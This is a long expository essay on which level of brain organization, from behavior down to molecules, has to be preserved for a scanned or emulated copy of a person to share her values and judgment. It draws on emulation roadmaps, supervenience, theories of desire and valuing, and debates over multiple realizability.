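# The level of brain organization at which a person's values and judgment are realized

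## The question and the levels of description in a brain

Neuroscientists can describe the same brain as a mass of molecules, as cells that meet at synapses, as circuits, as a set of functions, or only by the behavior it produces. Each of these is a level of description, a choice about which parts and variables to mention. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about which level is detailed enough to determine what a particular person values and how that person judges. The debate took its modern shape in 1960, when the philosopher Hilary Putnam compared the mind's relation to the brain with an abstract computing machine's relation to the hardware that runs it. Wilson and Craver (2006) trace this history in *Realization*. Proposals to scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer have since made the question practical, because whoever builds such a model must decide what to include.

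Suppose a research institute wants a copy of one of its researchers to review more work than she can manage. In the twenty years her colleagues have worked with her, she has reported results that contradict her own hypotheses, declined authorship on papers she has not checked, and withheld opinions that others would give on thin evidence. Whoever specifies the copy must decide whether it has to preserve every protein in her neurons, only the wiring, or only the results of her reviews. Her colleagues will be inclined to trust the copy because they trust her, but this makes sense only if the copy preserves whatever earned their trust. The specification can leave open the separate questions of whether the copy would be conscious or would be the same person.

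Her values are what she cares about and how she ranks outcomes, including how she would rank them in new situations and after reflection. Her judgment is how she weighs reasons, evidence and uncertainty when she makes a decision, including knowing when to hold back. A colleague might share her values but not her judgment. For example, he might care about honesty as much as she does and still publish too early because he thinks his evidence is stronger than it is. Both definitions cover what she would do as well as what she has done, so even a complete archive of her past reviews is not the same as her values.

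### The parts of a brain and the ladder of levels

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain. In the standard description from the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke, each has a cell body, an axon that sends messages and dendrites that receive them. One neuron signals another by releasing chemicals called neurotransmitters across a tiny gap, the synapse. An ion channel is a protein that forms a pore in the neuron's membrane and lets charged atoms through. When thousands of sodium channels open together, they produce the rising phase of the electrical pulse that travels down the axon.

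A neuromodulator, such as dopamine or serotonin, changes the way many neurons respond rather than carrying one specific message. According to *Neuromodulation and Individuality*, neuromodulators often cannot make a neuron fire by themselves, but they alter its properties and filter its response to ordinary neurotransmitters. A circuit is a group of neurons connected in a pattern that lets them perform an operation together.

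In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) arranged the possible descriptions of a brain in eleven levels. They adapted the list from one proposed by John Fiala, a workshop participant. The grouping in the left-hand column below does not come from their list, which has no level for behavior alone.

| Group | Level in the roadmap | What the description contains |
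|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | None | Inputs and outputs only |
| Functional | 1. Computational module | High-level representations of information and how the brain processes it |
| Functional | 2. Brain region connectivity | Areas as functional modules, with connections common to the whole species |
| Circuit | 3. Analog network population model | Populations of neurons, their connections and their activity averaged over time |
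| Synaptic | 4. Spiking neural network | Adds the firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| Synaptic | 5. Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages and states of modulation |
| Molecular | 6. Metabolome | Adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| Molecular | 7. Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
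| Molecular | 8. States of protein complexes | Adds how proteins assemble into larger units |
| Molecular | 9. Distribution of complexes | Adds where those units sit inside the cell |
| Molecular | 10. Stochastic behavior of single molecules | Adds the positions of individual molecules |
| Molecular | 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

From level 4 to level 10, each description keeps everything in the one above and adds to it. The top levels don't follow this pattern. At level 2, the connections follow a plan that all humans share, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference between a scrupulous researcher and a careless one. That difference would have to lie inside the modules. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that coarse models require far more understanding of what the brain is doing, while fine models require far more computing power. A modeler at the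 bottom level needs an enormous number of simple facts, such as where each molecule is, whereas one at the top needs far fewer but very complicated facts, such as the content of a person's thoughts.

Size is only part of what changes as we move down the table. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, separates several orderings that discussions of the brain tend to confuse. In an ordering by size, cells stand above molecules because they are bigger. In an ordering by abstraction, the higher and lower descriptions apply to the same whole object. In Wilson and Craver's example, a scarlet mousetrap is thereby red, but scarlet is not a small piece of red. In an ordering by explanatory role, something stands below an activity only if it is a working part of that activity. Craver's example is a pool player named Eric. Eric's hair is part of him but contributes nothing to his winning shot, whereas the molecules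 that cross from his nerves to his muscles do contribute. How the parts are arranged also matters. If someone rebuilt the cells of a hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, into a bust of the Dalai Lama, the mass would stay the same but the cells could no longer process information as a hippocampus does.

The roadmap's ladder mixes these orderings. The step from level 2 to level 1 is mostly a change in abstraction, and the step from level 8 to level 9 adds location without going to anything smaller. This is harmless for planning a scan, but it can lead to wrong conclusions about values. Dopamine molecules are tiny, but a change in their concentration can alter the responses of a great many neurons at once, so their effects aren't limited to tiny events. Likewise, the molecular level's place at the bottom of the ladder is no reason to think that a person's honesty is really located there.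 The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that many philosophers of neuroscience prefer to think of levels as different simplifications of a single integrated model, so that choosing a level means choosing which details to leave out.

### Realization and sufficient grain

A physical state or process realizes a mental state when the mental state exists, on a given occasion, in virtue of that state or process. In Wilson and Craver's working formula, an object's property B realizes its property A when having B is enough for having A, though A could exist without B. For example, a spring trap catches mice in virtue of its trigger, latch and bar, but a pit catches them without any of these parts.

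Realizing something is different from causing it. Craver retells a story about a cookbook that said microwave ovens excite molecules, which then rub together and heat the soup by friction. The book was wrong because the soup's being hot consists in the motion of its molecules and is not a further effect of that motion. In the same way, if some pattern of neural activity realizes the researcher's concern for accuracy, the pattern does not cause the concern as a later event.

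Grain is the amount of detail that a description keeps, and a coarse grain treats many different physical states as the same. A grain is sufficient if any two brains that match at that grain also match in values and judgment. In symbols, let D(b) be the description of brain b at some grain, V(b) the person's values and J(b) the person's judgment. The grain is sufficient when, for every possible pair of brains b₁ and b₂,

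D(b₁) = D(b₂) implies V(b₁) = V(b₂) and J(b₁) = J(b₂).

Two people with identical molecules would share their values, but people who share their values may still differ in their molecules. Philosophers call this pattern supervenience. In *Supervenience*, Bennett (2025) explains the central idea in terms of copying, where anyone who duplicates the base (here, the molecules) also duplicates whatever supervenes on it.

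The definition includes the word "possible" because the test has to cover brains that nobody has but that someone could build, such as a copy. If the test covered only living people, fingerprints would wrongly count as fixing values. No two living people share a fingerprint, so it is trivially true that no two with the same fingerprint differ in their values.

A finer description that includes a sufficient one is also sufficient, so if the synaptic levels determine the researcher's values, level 7 does too, with much detail that isn't needed. The useful question is therefore how coarse a description can be and still distinguish people with different values. A neuroscientist or an engineer must be able to give the description without already knowing what she values, which rules out a list of her values. The answer may differ for values and judgment. A fairly coarse description might determine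 that she cares about accuracy, while her sense of when a result is too weak to publish depends on finer detail.

Matching the brain alone might also not be enough, however fine the detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The forgery has the same colors, shape and weight as the original, but it is not an El Greco, because authorship depends on a painting's history rather than its physical properties. Some facts about the mind similarly depend on things outside the brain. Bennett notes that a hallucination and an accurate perception could involve identical brain activity. Loyalty to a particular colleague may be similar, since it depends partly on who that colleague is. This seems a modest complication for a copy that goes on working among the same people, and most of what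 her colleagues mean by integrity seems to depend on the brain itself, though that is an assumption some philosophers of mind would contest.

### What it means for values to depend on a level

Someone who claims that values depend on brain chemistry or wiring could be answering any of three questions. Evidence that settles one often doesn't settle the others.

*Which components, when altered, change a value?* This is a causal question, and experimenters approach it by removing or stimulating a component and observing the effect on the whole. But almost any component can pass this test. A toxin that blocked the researcher's sodium channels would end her preference for honest reporting, along with her ability to recognize a chair, but nobody would infer from this that her honesty consists in sodium channels.

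*What constitutes the value?* The answer is whatever a person's having the value consists in, and by Craver's standard a part belongs in that answer only if it contributes to the activity in question. The line between constituents and mere causes is not always sharp. Wilson and Craver discuss the beating of the heart. Although the heart seems to beat by itself, explaining its rate requires including nerve signals and circulating hormones from outside it, and they count such context as part of what realizes the beating. Neuromodulators raise the same difficulty for values. One can regard dopamine as a background condition under which a circuit does its valuing, or as part of the valuing itself, and showing that a drug changes someone's choices does not settle which is right.

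*What must someone record to tell this person from another?* A component can be indispensable and still not need recording. Sodium channels work in much the same way in every human brain, so an engineer could take their general behavior from a textbook, but no textbook contains the researcher's particular pattern of synapses. Other features may be worth recording only as clues. The visible size of a synapse, for example, hints at its strength. How good such clues are remains uncertain, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe inferring a brain's function from its structure as an unsolved problem. The record must distinguish the researcher from anyone whose values or judgment differ from hers, in a form from which a builder can reconstruct the difference. A record that only identifies her, as a fingerprint would, is not enough.

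### Simulation and emulation

The roadmap distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also matches its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of description. The terms come from computing, where an emulator of an old computer reproduces the contents of memory and the steps of the processor but ignores the electronics underneath. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, illustrate the difference with two weather models. One extrapolates from the temperature and rainfall of previous days, and the other computes the movement of air. Both might predict the same rain tomorrow, but Linssen and Koene expect the more detailed mechanistic model to do better in conditions it wasn't adjusted for.

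Sandberg and Bostrom also give a stricter version. Suppose a system has a state x(t) that changes under an input I by the rule

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),

and produces the output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X(t), its own rule F and its own output function G simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

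The definition does not specify what x contains, and the choice of x sets the level of description. If x lists the average activity of populations of neurons, a model can emulate the brain at level 3 while getting every individual synapse wrong. The term "emulation" is therefore incomplete without a stated level. A builder can also use different levels for different parts of the same brain.

Taken strictly, the definition is also too demanding. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the model behaves in a way the original might have. This standard seems right for values, since the researcher would not judge evidence differently if a few of her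 synapses had happened to fail one day.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a thought experiment about a language model that has learned from a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary records little about a person, and a system that learned from decades of the researcher's reviews, letters and arguments would have much more information. It would still be a behavioral imitator, which is a system trained to produce a person's outputs whether or not its inner workings resemble the person's brain.

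The sufficient grain affects which of these copies could deserve the researcher's inherited trust. If a functional description is enough, then neurons are dispensable, and a behavioral imitator might qualify, provided that its training gave it the same functions and not just the same answers on the cases in the archive. If the sufficient grain is synaptic or molecular, matching her outputs gives no assurance by itself, and the builder of an emulation has to find out how much of the brain the model must capture. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the neurons' support cells), hormones, ion concentrations and the rules by which synapses change among the things that could prove necessary, and they regard the question as strictly empirical. They estimate that images of a whole human brain at synaptic resolution would fill between 2 and 2.8 trillion gigabytes. Such images are usually made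 with electron microscopy, which captures very little about molecules. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some scale between atoms and the whole brain the finer detail stops mattering, and they accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without such a scale.

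## What valuing is, and which level each theory points to

Whether brain detail stops mattering to a person's values below some scale depends partly on what a value is. If the researcher's concern for accuracy is a tendency to act in certain ways, then a system with the same tendencies has the same concern. If it is a state of the brain's learning machinery, a system could act exactly as she does without having it. Philosophers have mostly debated this as a question about desire, which covers wanting tea as well as wanting one's field to get things right. Some think a value is just a desire, while others think a value also needs a special source or the person's endorsement.

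One way to compare the theories is by what each implies about a perfect behavioral match, a system that would produce the same words and movements as the researcher in every situation she could face. Nobody could check the match completely, because many of those situations will never arise. If a theory implies that any such system shares her values, then the behavioral level is sufficient according to that theory.

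### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is in its simplest form that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, since a woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter but presumably doesn't want to. Michael Smith's version adds belief, so that a person desires an outcome if she is disposed to do whatever she thinks is likely to produce it. The Atheist Ethicist blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) quotes a similar definition from Robert Stalnaker, on which she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce the outcome if her beliefs were true. A person can have such a disposition without acting on it, as when someone wants a mango but stays at home because the shop is too far away.

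Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a desire, on Smith's view, as a functional role, a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Because it refers to beliefs, the theory points to the functional level rather than to behavior alone. An honest researcher and an ambitious one will both report a failed experiment if the ambitious one believes that candor wins admiration. They will act differently once someone persuades them that candor is ruining their reputations. A copy that perfectly matches one researcher's behavior must also match it after that change in belief, so its behavior would normally reveal which researcher it resembles, though a record of past choices might not. The difference would stay hidden only if no evidence could change the ambitious researcher's belief. A perfect behavioral match therefore comes close to guaranteeing the same desires.

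It is less clear that a disposition is enough for a desire. Stalnaker's critic Graham Oddie uses a case in which a demon plants a chip in the brain of a man called Radioman, who then turns on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. Radioman sees nothing good in this, yet by Stalnaker's definition he desires it. In a chapter discussed in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 18* (2018), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker defend a one-way thesis, that anyone who desires something is disposed to act in ways she takes to promote it. Radioman doesn't refute that thesis, because he has the disposition without the desire. But the one-way thesis doesn't support the guarantee, because if dispositions can exist without desires, a copy could match all of the researcher's dispositions and want none of what she wants.

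Ruth Millikan and David Papineau offer another repair, on which a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce action. Millikan derives functions from a history of selection, so on her version, as with the forged El Greco, no description of the brain as it is now would be enough to establish that a state is a desire, however detailed the description.

### Desire as what makes sense of behavior

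Other theories don't identify a single essential feature. A person who wants something typically acts to get it, enjoys the prospect, thinks it good and keeps noticing reasons for it. Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring about someone similarly combines motivation, feeling, attention and fitting emotions, such as fear when the person is in danger. It extends easily to a researcher who cares about accuracy, winces at a mislabeled graph and feels relief when a replication succeeds.

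Philosophers who accept such a list of features disagree about what has to have them. For functionalists such as David Lewis, a desire is an internal state that plays enough of these causal roles. For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson, it is a state of the whole organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that on this view a creature has a desire because its behavior justifies interpreting it as having one. The interpreter must follow general principles, such as the principle that creatures take suitable means to their ends. In Daniel Dennett's version, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent.

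Interpretationism is the theory that most clearly makes behavior sufficient for having particular values. An interpreter would have the same grounds for ascribing values to the researcher and to a perfect behavioral match, and on this view there is no further fact about what either of them values. If two readings of her character fit her equally well, both also fit the copy. A builder could then ignore her neurons except as a means of getting the behavior right. Critics find this too permissive because a machine that only looked up stored replies would count as having values. Lewis's functionalism avoids that result by requiring the right internal state, so on his theory a behavioral match doesn't guarantee the same values.

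### Desire as reward learning

Timothy Schroeder uses neuroscience to explain desire. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) lists three candidates for its essence: that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, and that it opens a creature to reward-based learning. He defends the third in his book *Three Faces of Desire*. In reward-based learning, a signal from the brain's reward system strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before. On this account, an organism desires an outcome if its representations of that outcome drive such learning. The researcher wants accuracy if representing a result as accurate helps to trigger the signal and so shapes her later habits. Her actions and feelings about accuracy are normal effects of the desire but not part of it. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly later used this account as the basis for a theory of moral character, which they present in *In Praise of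 Desire*.

Carolyn Morillo looks at the same dopamine-releasing system and concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure, which she identifies with the release of dopamine. Evidence reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favors Schroeder on one point, that pleasure is probably something other than dopamine release. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats deprived of that system still seem to enjoy tastes. But this doesn't show that desire is learning, because both pleasure and desire could still be elsewhere in the brain.

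Dopamine carries the signal in people, but Schroeder's definition mentions only learning and what drives it, so another chemical could in principle play the same role. The account therefore points to a functional description of the reward circuit, which must include the update rules, the processes by which experience changes synapses and neurons. An imitation of the researcher with its learning switched off might answer every question correctly for an afternoon and have none of her desires. Over several years its behavior would diverge from hers, because she would go on learning. Even an imitation that matched her behavior for a lifetime might not have her desires, since its behavior might change at the right times through some process other than reward learning.

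A parent's readiness to help a child varies with mood, sleepiness and how soon the benefit will come, but it would be odd to conclude that the parent wants the child's welfare less when drowsy. This supports the theory that desire is a learning mechanism, since the strength of such a mechanism can stay constant while its effects fluctuate. Holistic theories can accommodate this too. A drawback is that the theory allows a creature to want sunny days without enjoying them, being bothered by clouds or being moved to do anything. Schroeder therefore has to treat the ordinary concept of desire as a poor guide to what desire is, and several critics don't accept this.

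### The difference between wanting and valuing

None of these theories yet separates what a person values from what she merely wants. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Although he wants to do this, he places no value at all on his opponent's injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh.

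A person can also have a lasting desire without valuing what he desires. One celibate man may think he is giving up something good for something better, while another, who believes his sexual desires are the devil's work, thinks he is losing nothing. Watson concludes that valuing differs from wanting in why a person wants something, not in what he wants. He identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that the person would, in a cool and honest moment, say define a good and defensible life. Upbringing alone doesn't make something a value. For example, a person trained to dread divorce may still dread it after concluding that there is no reason to stay married.

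Harry Frankfurt had made a similar distinction in a 1971 essay that Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. He describes two drug addicts whose addictions have the same physiological basis and who both always give in. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to move him instead. Frankfurt calls this desire about which desire should move him a second-order volition. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel conflicting urges but doesn't care which of them moves him.

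Watson objects that second-order volitions are just more desires, and that someone could be equally indifferent to those. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit himself so decisively to a desire that no question about higher-order desires remains, but Watson finds this arbitrary. In Watson's view, people ask which course of action is worth taking, and their wishes about their desires follow from the answer. He seems right that adding higher-order desires doesn't by itself explain why one desire represents the person's own standpoint. But his alternative relies on the notion of an evaluative judgment, and he admits that it is hard to give a nontrivial account of valuing.

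On either version, a description of the craving alone can't be sufficient, even if it covers every molecule involved, because the craving is the same in both addicts. They differ in how it relates to the rest of the mind. A functional description could capture this difference if it recorded which attitudes are about other attitudes and which arise from a judgment that something is worth doing. Behavior would usually show the difference too, since the unwilling addict struggles and tries every cure he can think of. But Watson warns that the distinction will be hard to draw in behavioral terms, because valuing something already involves being disposed to pursue it. A system might reproduce the unwilling addict's struggles and protests without containing anything that rejects the craving, so a perfect behavioral match is strong evidence of shared values but doesn't guarantee them.

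An unwilling addict disowns his craving, which is a problem for theories that equate values with the strongest desires. If a desire's strength is its power over action, he wants the drug more than anything, and these theories wrongly imply that he values it most. A dispositional theorist can reply that valuing is a disposition to take a favorable attitude under suitable conditions, a kind of theory Smith (1989) discusses. Calm reflection would be a natural condition to choose. An interpretationist can point to the whole pattern of the addict's life, including his visits to clinics and his apologies. Schroeder can reply that a fairly weak desire may have disproportionate effects on action. That reply is weaker if the drug also drives a lot of reward learning, because on his theory the amount of learning is the natural measure of a desire's strength.

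### Desires that never show

Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures that are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather (quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018). They have beliefs, emotions and desires, but no disposition to act. One that longs for rain behaves the same as one that longs for sun, since neither does anything. If the case is coherent, the level of behavior is too coarse to distinguish the desires of every possible mind.

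Defenders of the action-based theory can call these attitudes wishes and reserve "desire" for what action could bring about. This saves the definition, but a copy that lost all of the researcher's hopes about things beyond her control would have lost some of what she cares about. Defenders can also say that the creatures would act if they could. Milligan answers in *Whimsical Desires* that if the conditions for triggering a disposition are broad enough, everyone with a desire will trivially count as having a matching disposition. A more promising reply is to include dispositions to think and feel as well as to act, a view Owens (2014) defends. The rain-lover would then differ from the sun-lover in being disposed to cheer up when clouds gather. But dispositions to feel are not outward behavior, so this reply concedes the point about grain.

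Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts the argument against treating desire as a disposition to act but finds little argument for the link to pleasure. Schroeder can credit the Weather Watchers with desires if representations of the weather drive reward learning in them. Davidson's interpreter would have no behavior to interpret. The case is also a problem for Watson, who holds that an alleged evaluation is disconfirmed if it never inclines a person to act in appropriate circumstances. He could reply that such circumstances never occur for the Weather Watchers.

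This example supports only limited conclusions about a copy of the researcher, who talks and acts all day. Putnam's example is closer to her situation because it involves people who can act but choose to hide signs of pain. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) argues against logical behaviorism, the doctrine that statements about the mind mean something about actual or possible behavior. He imagines "super-spartans" who have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They dislike pain as much as anyone, but admit to it in pleasant voices. Their successors, the super-super-spartans, pretend not even to know what pain is, while privately thinking that in another minute they will scream and disgrace the family. They behave like people who feel no pain, but unlike those people, they want their pain to stop.

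*Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms* offers a behaviorist reply. Behaviorists have typically claimed only that being in one state of mind rather than another makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, and that difference need not be moaning. Putnam himself describes such a difference when he imagines a super-spartan who abandons the ideology, starts to wince, and reports that the pains are no worse than before. A perfect behavioral match for the super-spartan would have to respond in the same way to abandoning the ideology.

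A spartan whom nothing could convert is a harder case for the behaviorist, who could reply that she is disposed to scream but that her training always masks the disposition. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) argue against a similar reply in the debate about rule-following. They deny that people have straightforward dispositions masked by contrary dispositions of their own, when some of the contrary ones are relatively permanent and intrinsic. This is disputed, as *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* shows, but if Handfield and Bird are right, the spartan has no hidden disposition to scream, and her dislike of pain must consist in something other than a disposition to behave. Putnam suggests that investigators could find it by studying her brain and using a well-tested theory of how brains like hers work.

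Most people are not this opaque, and a hidden desire is not necessarily a hidden value. A reviewer might badly want a rival to fail but never let that affect what she writes. By Watson's standard, she may value fairness as fully as a colleague without that desire. Her record would justify trusting her to be fair, even though a copy of her without the grudge would want different things.

### Judgment as a separate competence

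Judgment raises the question of grain again, and the answer may be different. Watson contrasts two views of practical reason by means of decision theory. A person assigns a value u(s) to each possible outcome s and a probability P(s | a) to that outcome if she performs action a. The expected desirability of the action is

E(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(s),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. On the view that Watson associates with David Hume, reason estimates the probabilities and does the calculation but has nothing to say about the values. On Plato's view, reason also determines what has value and how much.

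Suppose the researcher counts publishing a true result as a gain of 1, publishing a false one as a loss of 9, and waiting as zero. She should publish only if the probability that the result is true exceeds 0.9. If she puts it at 0.8, she waits. A colleague with the same values who puts it at 0.95 will publish, and the fault lies in his judgment. A third person might share his estimate and still wait because they fear error more, so a single decision doesn't show whether values or judgment produced it.

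On Hume's view, a copy could preserve either a person's values or their judgment without the other. Frankfurt allows for this when he says that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants without ever asking whether he should want it. Putnam gives a preference function and an inductive logic (a way of drawing conclusions from evidence) as examples of functional organization. In his view, neither depends on a particular chemistry, and each determines behavior only in combination with a person's other attitudes and circumstances.

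One can reasonably argue that behavior is enough for judgment, even if it isn't enough for values. People call someone's judgment good because of how she handles evidence, and a system that handled it equally well in every possible case would seem equally competent, whatever it cared about. The opposing argument is that judgment is a way of weighing reasons, so the right answers must come from the right process. Matching behavior may be enough for someone who needs reliable reviews, but it is very demanding in practice because small errors matter near a threshold. A copy that ranked accuracy above credit, as the researcher does, but whose estimates ran 0.1 too high would publish a result that she rated at 0.82, below her threshold. A coarse description might preserve her ranking but miss the calibration that makes her cautious.

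Even on Hume's view, values and judgment are not fully separate if values include how a person would rank outcomes after reflection. Watson notes that people often ask which option is most worth pursuing, and so form values about options they had never wanted. When the researcher first has to decide whether to publish a finding that could be misused, she must work out what is at stake and which of her existing concerns are relevant. A copy that weighed those considerations differently could end up with different values from hers, even if it began with an identical ranking. A sufficient description of her values in this fuller sense must therefore capture at least the part of her judgment that she uses to decide what matters.

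## Multiple realizability: whether different mechanisms can carry the same values

Multiple realizability is the thesis that different kinds of physical mechanism can realize the same kind of mental state. Most theories of desire identify it by what it does in a mind, such as guiding action or driving learning, without mentioning any particular material. If one of them is right, a system built very differently from a human brain could in principle care about accuracy as the researcher does. Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024) reports that the argument from multiple realizability against reducing minds to brains became the received view by the 1990s and remains mainstream, though Polger is among its critics. The thesis matters to someone building a copy because it seems to let them leave out much of the biology.

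### The argument of Putnam and Fodor

In 1967 Putnam was arguing against the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state, much as water is H₂O. He pointed out that mammals, reptiles and mollusks such as the octopus all seem to feel pain, though their brains differ greatly. If the identity theory is true, all these animals must share some physical and chemical state whenever they are in pain and at no other time. Putnam thought this almost certainly false of at least one mental state, and a single exception refutes a theory about all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the argument in roughly this form:

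1. Distinct kinds of physical state can realize at least some kinds of mental state.
2. If distinct kinds of physical state can realize a kind of mental state, then it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one kind of physical state.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the recent dispute is about whether the first premise is true of real minds and brains.

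Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 from psychology to every science above physics. He accepted that each particular mental event is a physical event, but denied that each kind of mental event corresponds to a kind in physics. His example was money. People pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing checks, and a physical description that covered every payment would be a long list of alternatives. The argument runs as follows:

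1. Sciences such as psychology and economics contain true generalizations about kinds of event, such as payments.
2. To reduce such a science to physics, someone must find laws that pair each of its kinds with a physical kind.
3. The events that belong to one of its kinds often have no physical description in common, so the only available partner is a list of alternatives.
4. Such a list is very unlikely to be a physical kind or to appear in a physical law.
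5. So the reduction very probably fails, even though every event is physical.

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example closer to everyday judgment. An American who has just seen a car crash runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. She will almost certainly dial 1 again. Anyone can predict this from what she saw, knows and intends, but not from a description of her muscle contractions so far. Similarly, the researcher's colleagues can predict that she will report an error in her own paper, whether she finds it while rereading or learns of it from a stranger's email.

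Putnam and Fodor were not writing about values, and comparisons between species help little here because animals such as octopuses don't hold the kind of values in question. An argument about values has to compare people with each other, or one person with herself at different times. Two reviewers may care equally about accuracy although one learned to from a strict supervisor and the other from an embarrassing retraction. Such different histories probably did not leave identical traces in their brains. The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that even one person's mental states at a single moment might be multiply realizable, though he stressed that nobody knew. Ronald Endicott pointed to evidence that different neural structures can support the same psychological function after an injury or during development.

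The researcher has also kept her standards for twenty years while her neurons continually replaced the proteins in their ion channels. This is weaker evidence for multiple realizability than it may appear, because a new protein of the same type leaves the mechanism unchanged. Her values could still depend on those exact types of protein.

Suppose that the argument does succeed for values. It then establishes that there are two possible brains b₁ and b₂ for which

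M(b₁) ≠ M(b₂) but V(b₁) = V(b₂),

where M(b) is a complete molecular description of brain b and V(b), as before, is the person's values. A molecular match would then be more than a copy needs. But the builder is looking for a coarser description that is still sufficient, and the existence of one pair with different molecules and the same values doesn't show that any particular one is. For example, the two reviewers may share a value despite their different molecules, and yet a wiring diagram might still be too coarse to determine what either of them values. The argument shows at most that some abstraction from physical detail is possible, not how much.

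David Lewis gave an early reply to the multiple realizability argument on behalf of the identity theory. Each week has only one winning lottery number, but it can be 03 one week and 61 the next. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in humans and a different one in mollusks. Defenders of this reply often cite temperature, which is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a plasma or a vacuum. The reply saves a modest form of the identity theory, but it leaves open whether a computer could have a state that deserves to be called caring about accuracy.

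### How finely to describe a value

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that mental states look multiply realized only because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Philosophers use one word, "pain," for what humans and octopuses feel, and then list the differences between their neurons. If they described both minds and brains coarsely, the two brains would have a good deal in common, and if they described both finely, the pains would differ as well.

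This objection is serious for values. "She cares about accuracy" is true of the researcher and of many other people. A finer description would include which errors trouble her most and how long she will delay a paper to run one more control experiment. Perhaps nobody else cares about accuracy in exactly that way. If so, the two reviewers are no longer an example of one value with two mechanisms.

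Weiskopf, in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, replies that the issue is whether the categories at the two levels match one to one, which they can fail to do even when both are coarse. His main example is lateral inhibition, in which an active cell in the eye quiets its neighbors, making edges look sharper. On the standard account, it also causes Mach bands, the illusory stripes that people and some animals see beside a gradual change in brightness. In the horseshoe crab, the inhibitory fibers form a nearly random tangle and use the transmitter histamine. In mammals, the process starts in specialized cells within a layered retina, and the transmitter is GABA. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that perform lateral inhibition without a transmitter.

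Weiskopf adds that the right level of detail depends on what we want to explain. The general category of lateral inhibition is enough to explain why an animal sees Mach bands at all, but explaining why the bands have a certain width requires the details of that animal's eye. He concedes that lateral inhibition may turn out not to produce Mach bands, though the different eyes would still have lateral inhibition in common.

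Critics also require the mechanisms to differ by more than a small variation. Lawrence Shapiro compares two mechanical watches, one of which runs fast because its spring is a slightly different length. These watches have the same mechanism, whereas a digital watch has a different one. Weiskopf thinks the retinas meet this requirement because they differ in cell types, chemistry and layout.

A well-known experiment on ferrets is harder to classify. Experimenters rerouted visual input to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing, and the animals could still see. According to Polger, skeptics reply that the rewired ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. The experiment therefore isn't a clear case of a different mechanism performing the same function.

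Weiskopf seems right that there can be good reasons for choosing a particular grain. In the researcher's case, the reasons come from what her colleagues rely on. They need the copy to agree with her about which results are too weak to publish, but they may not care whether it shares her irritation at typing errors. Bechtel and Mundale's objection still has some force, though, because the more exact the match her colleagues need, the fewer mechanisms can provide it.

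### Whether it is enough that thinking is computing

In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) argue against inferring multiple realizability from an analogy with computers. The inference is that the same word processor runs on many different machines, so if thinking is a kind of computing, different machines could think the same thoughts. Polger and Shapiro suggest that this analogy is a large part of why philosophers find multiple realizability so obvious.

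A process can resemble computing without being an instance of it. Digestion can be described as a function that turns undigested food into digested food, but that is no reason to call the stomach a computer. Polger and Shapiro discuss the work of Mazviita Chirimuuta, who regards the comparison between brains and computers as a useful analogy. She thinks many computational models in neuroscience explain why a neuron's response is useful without describing the process in the tissue that produces it.

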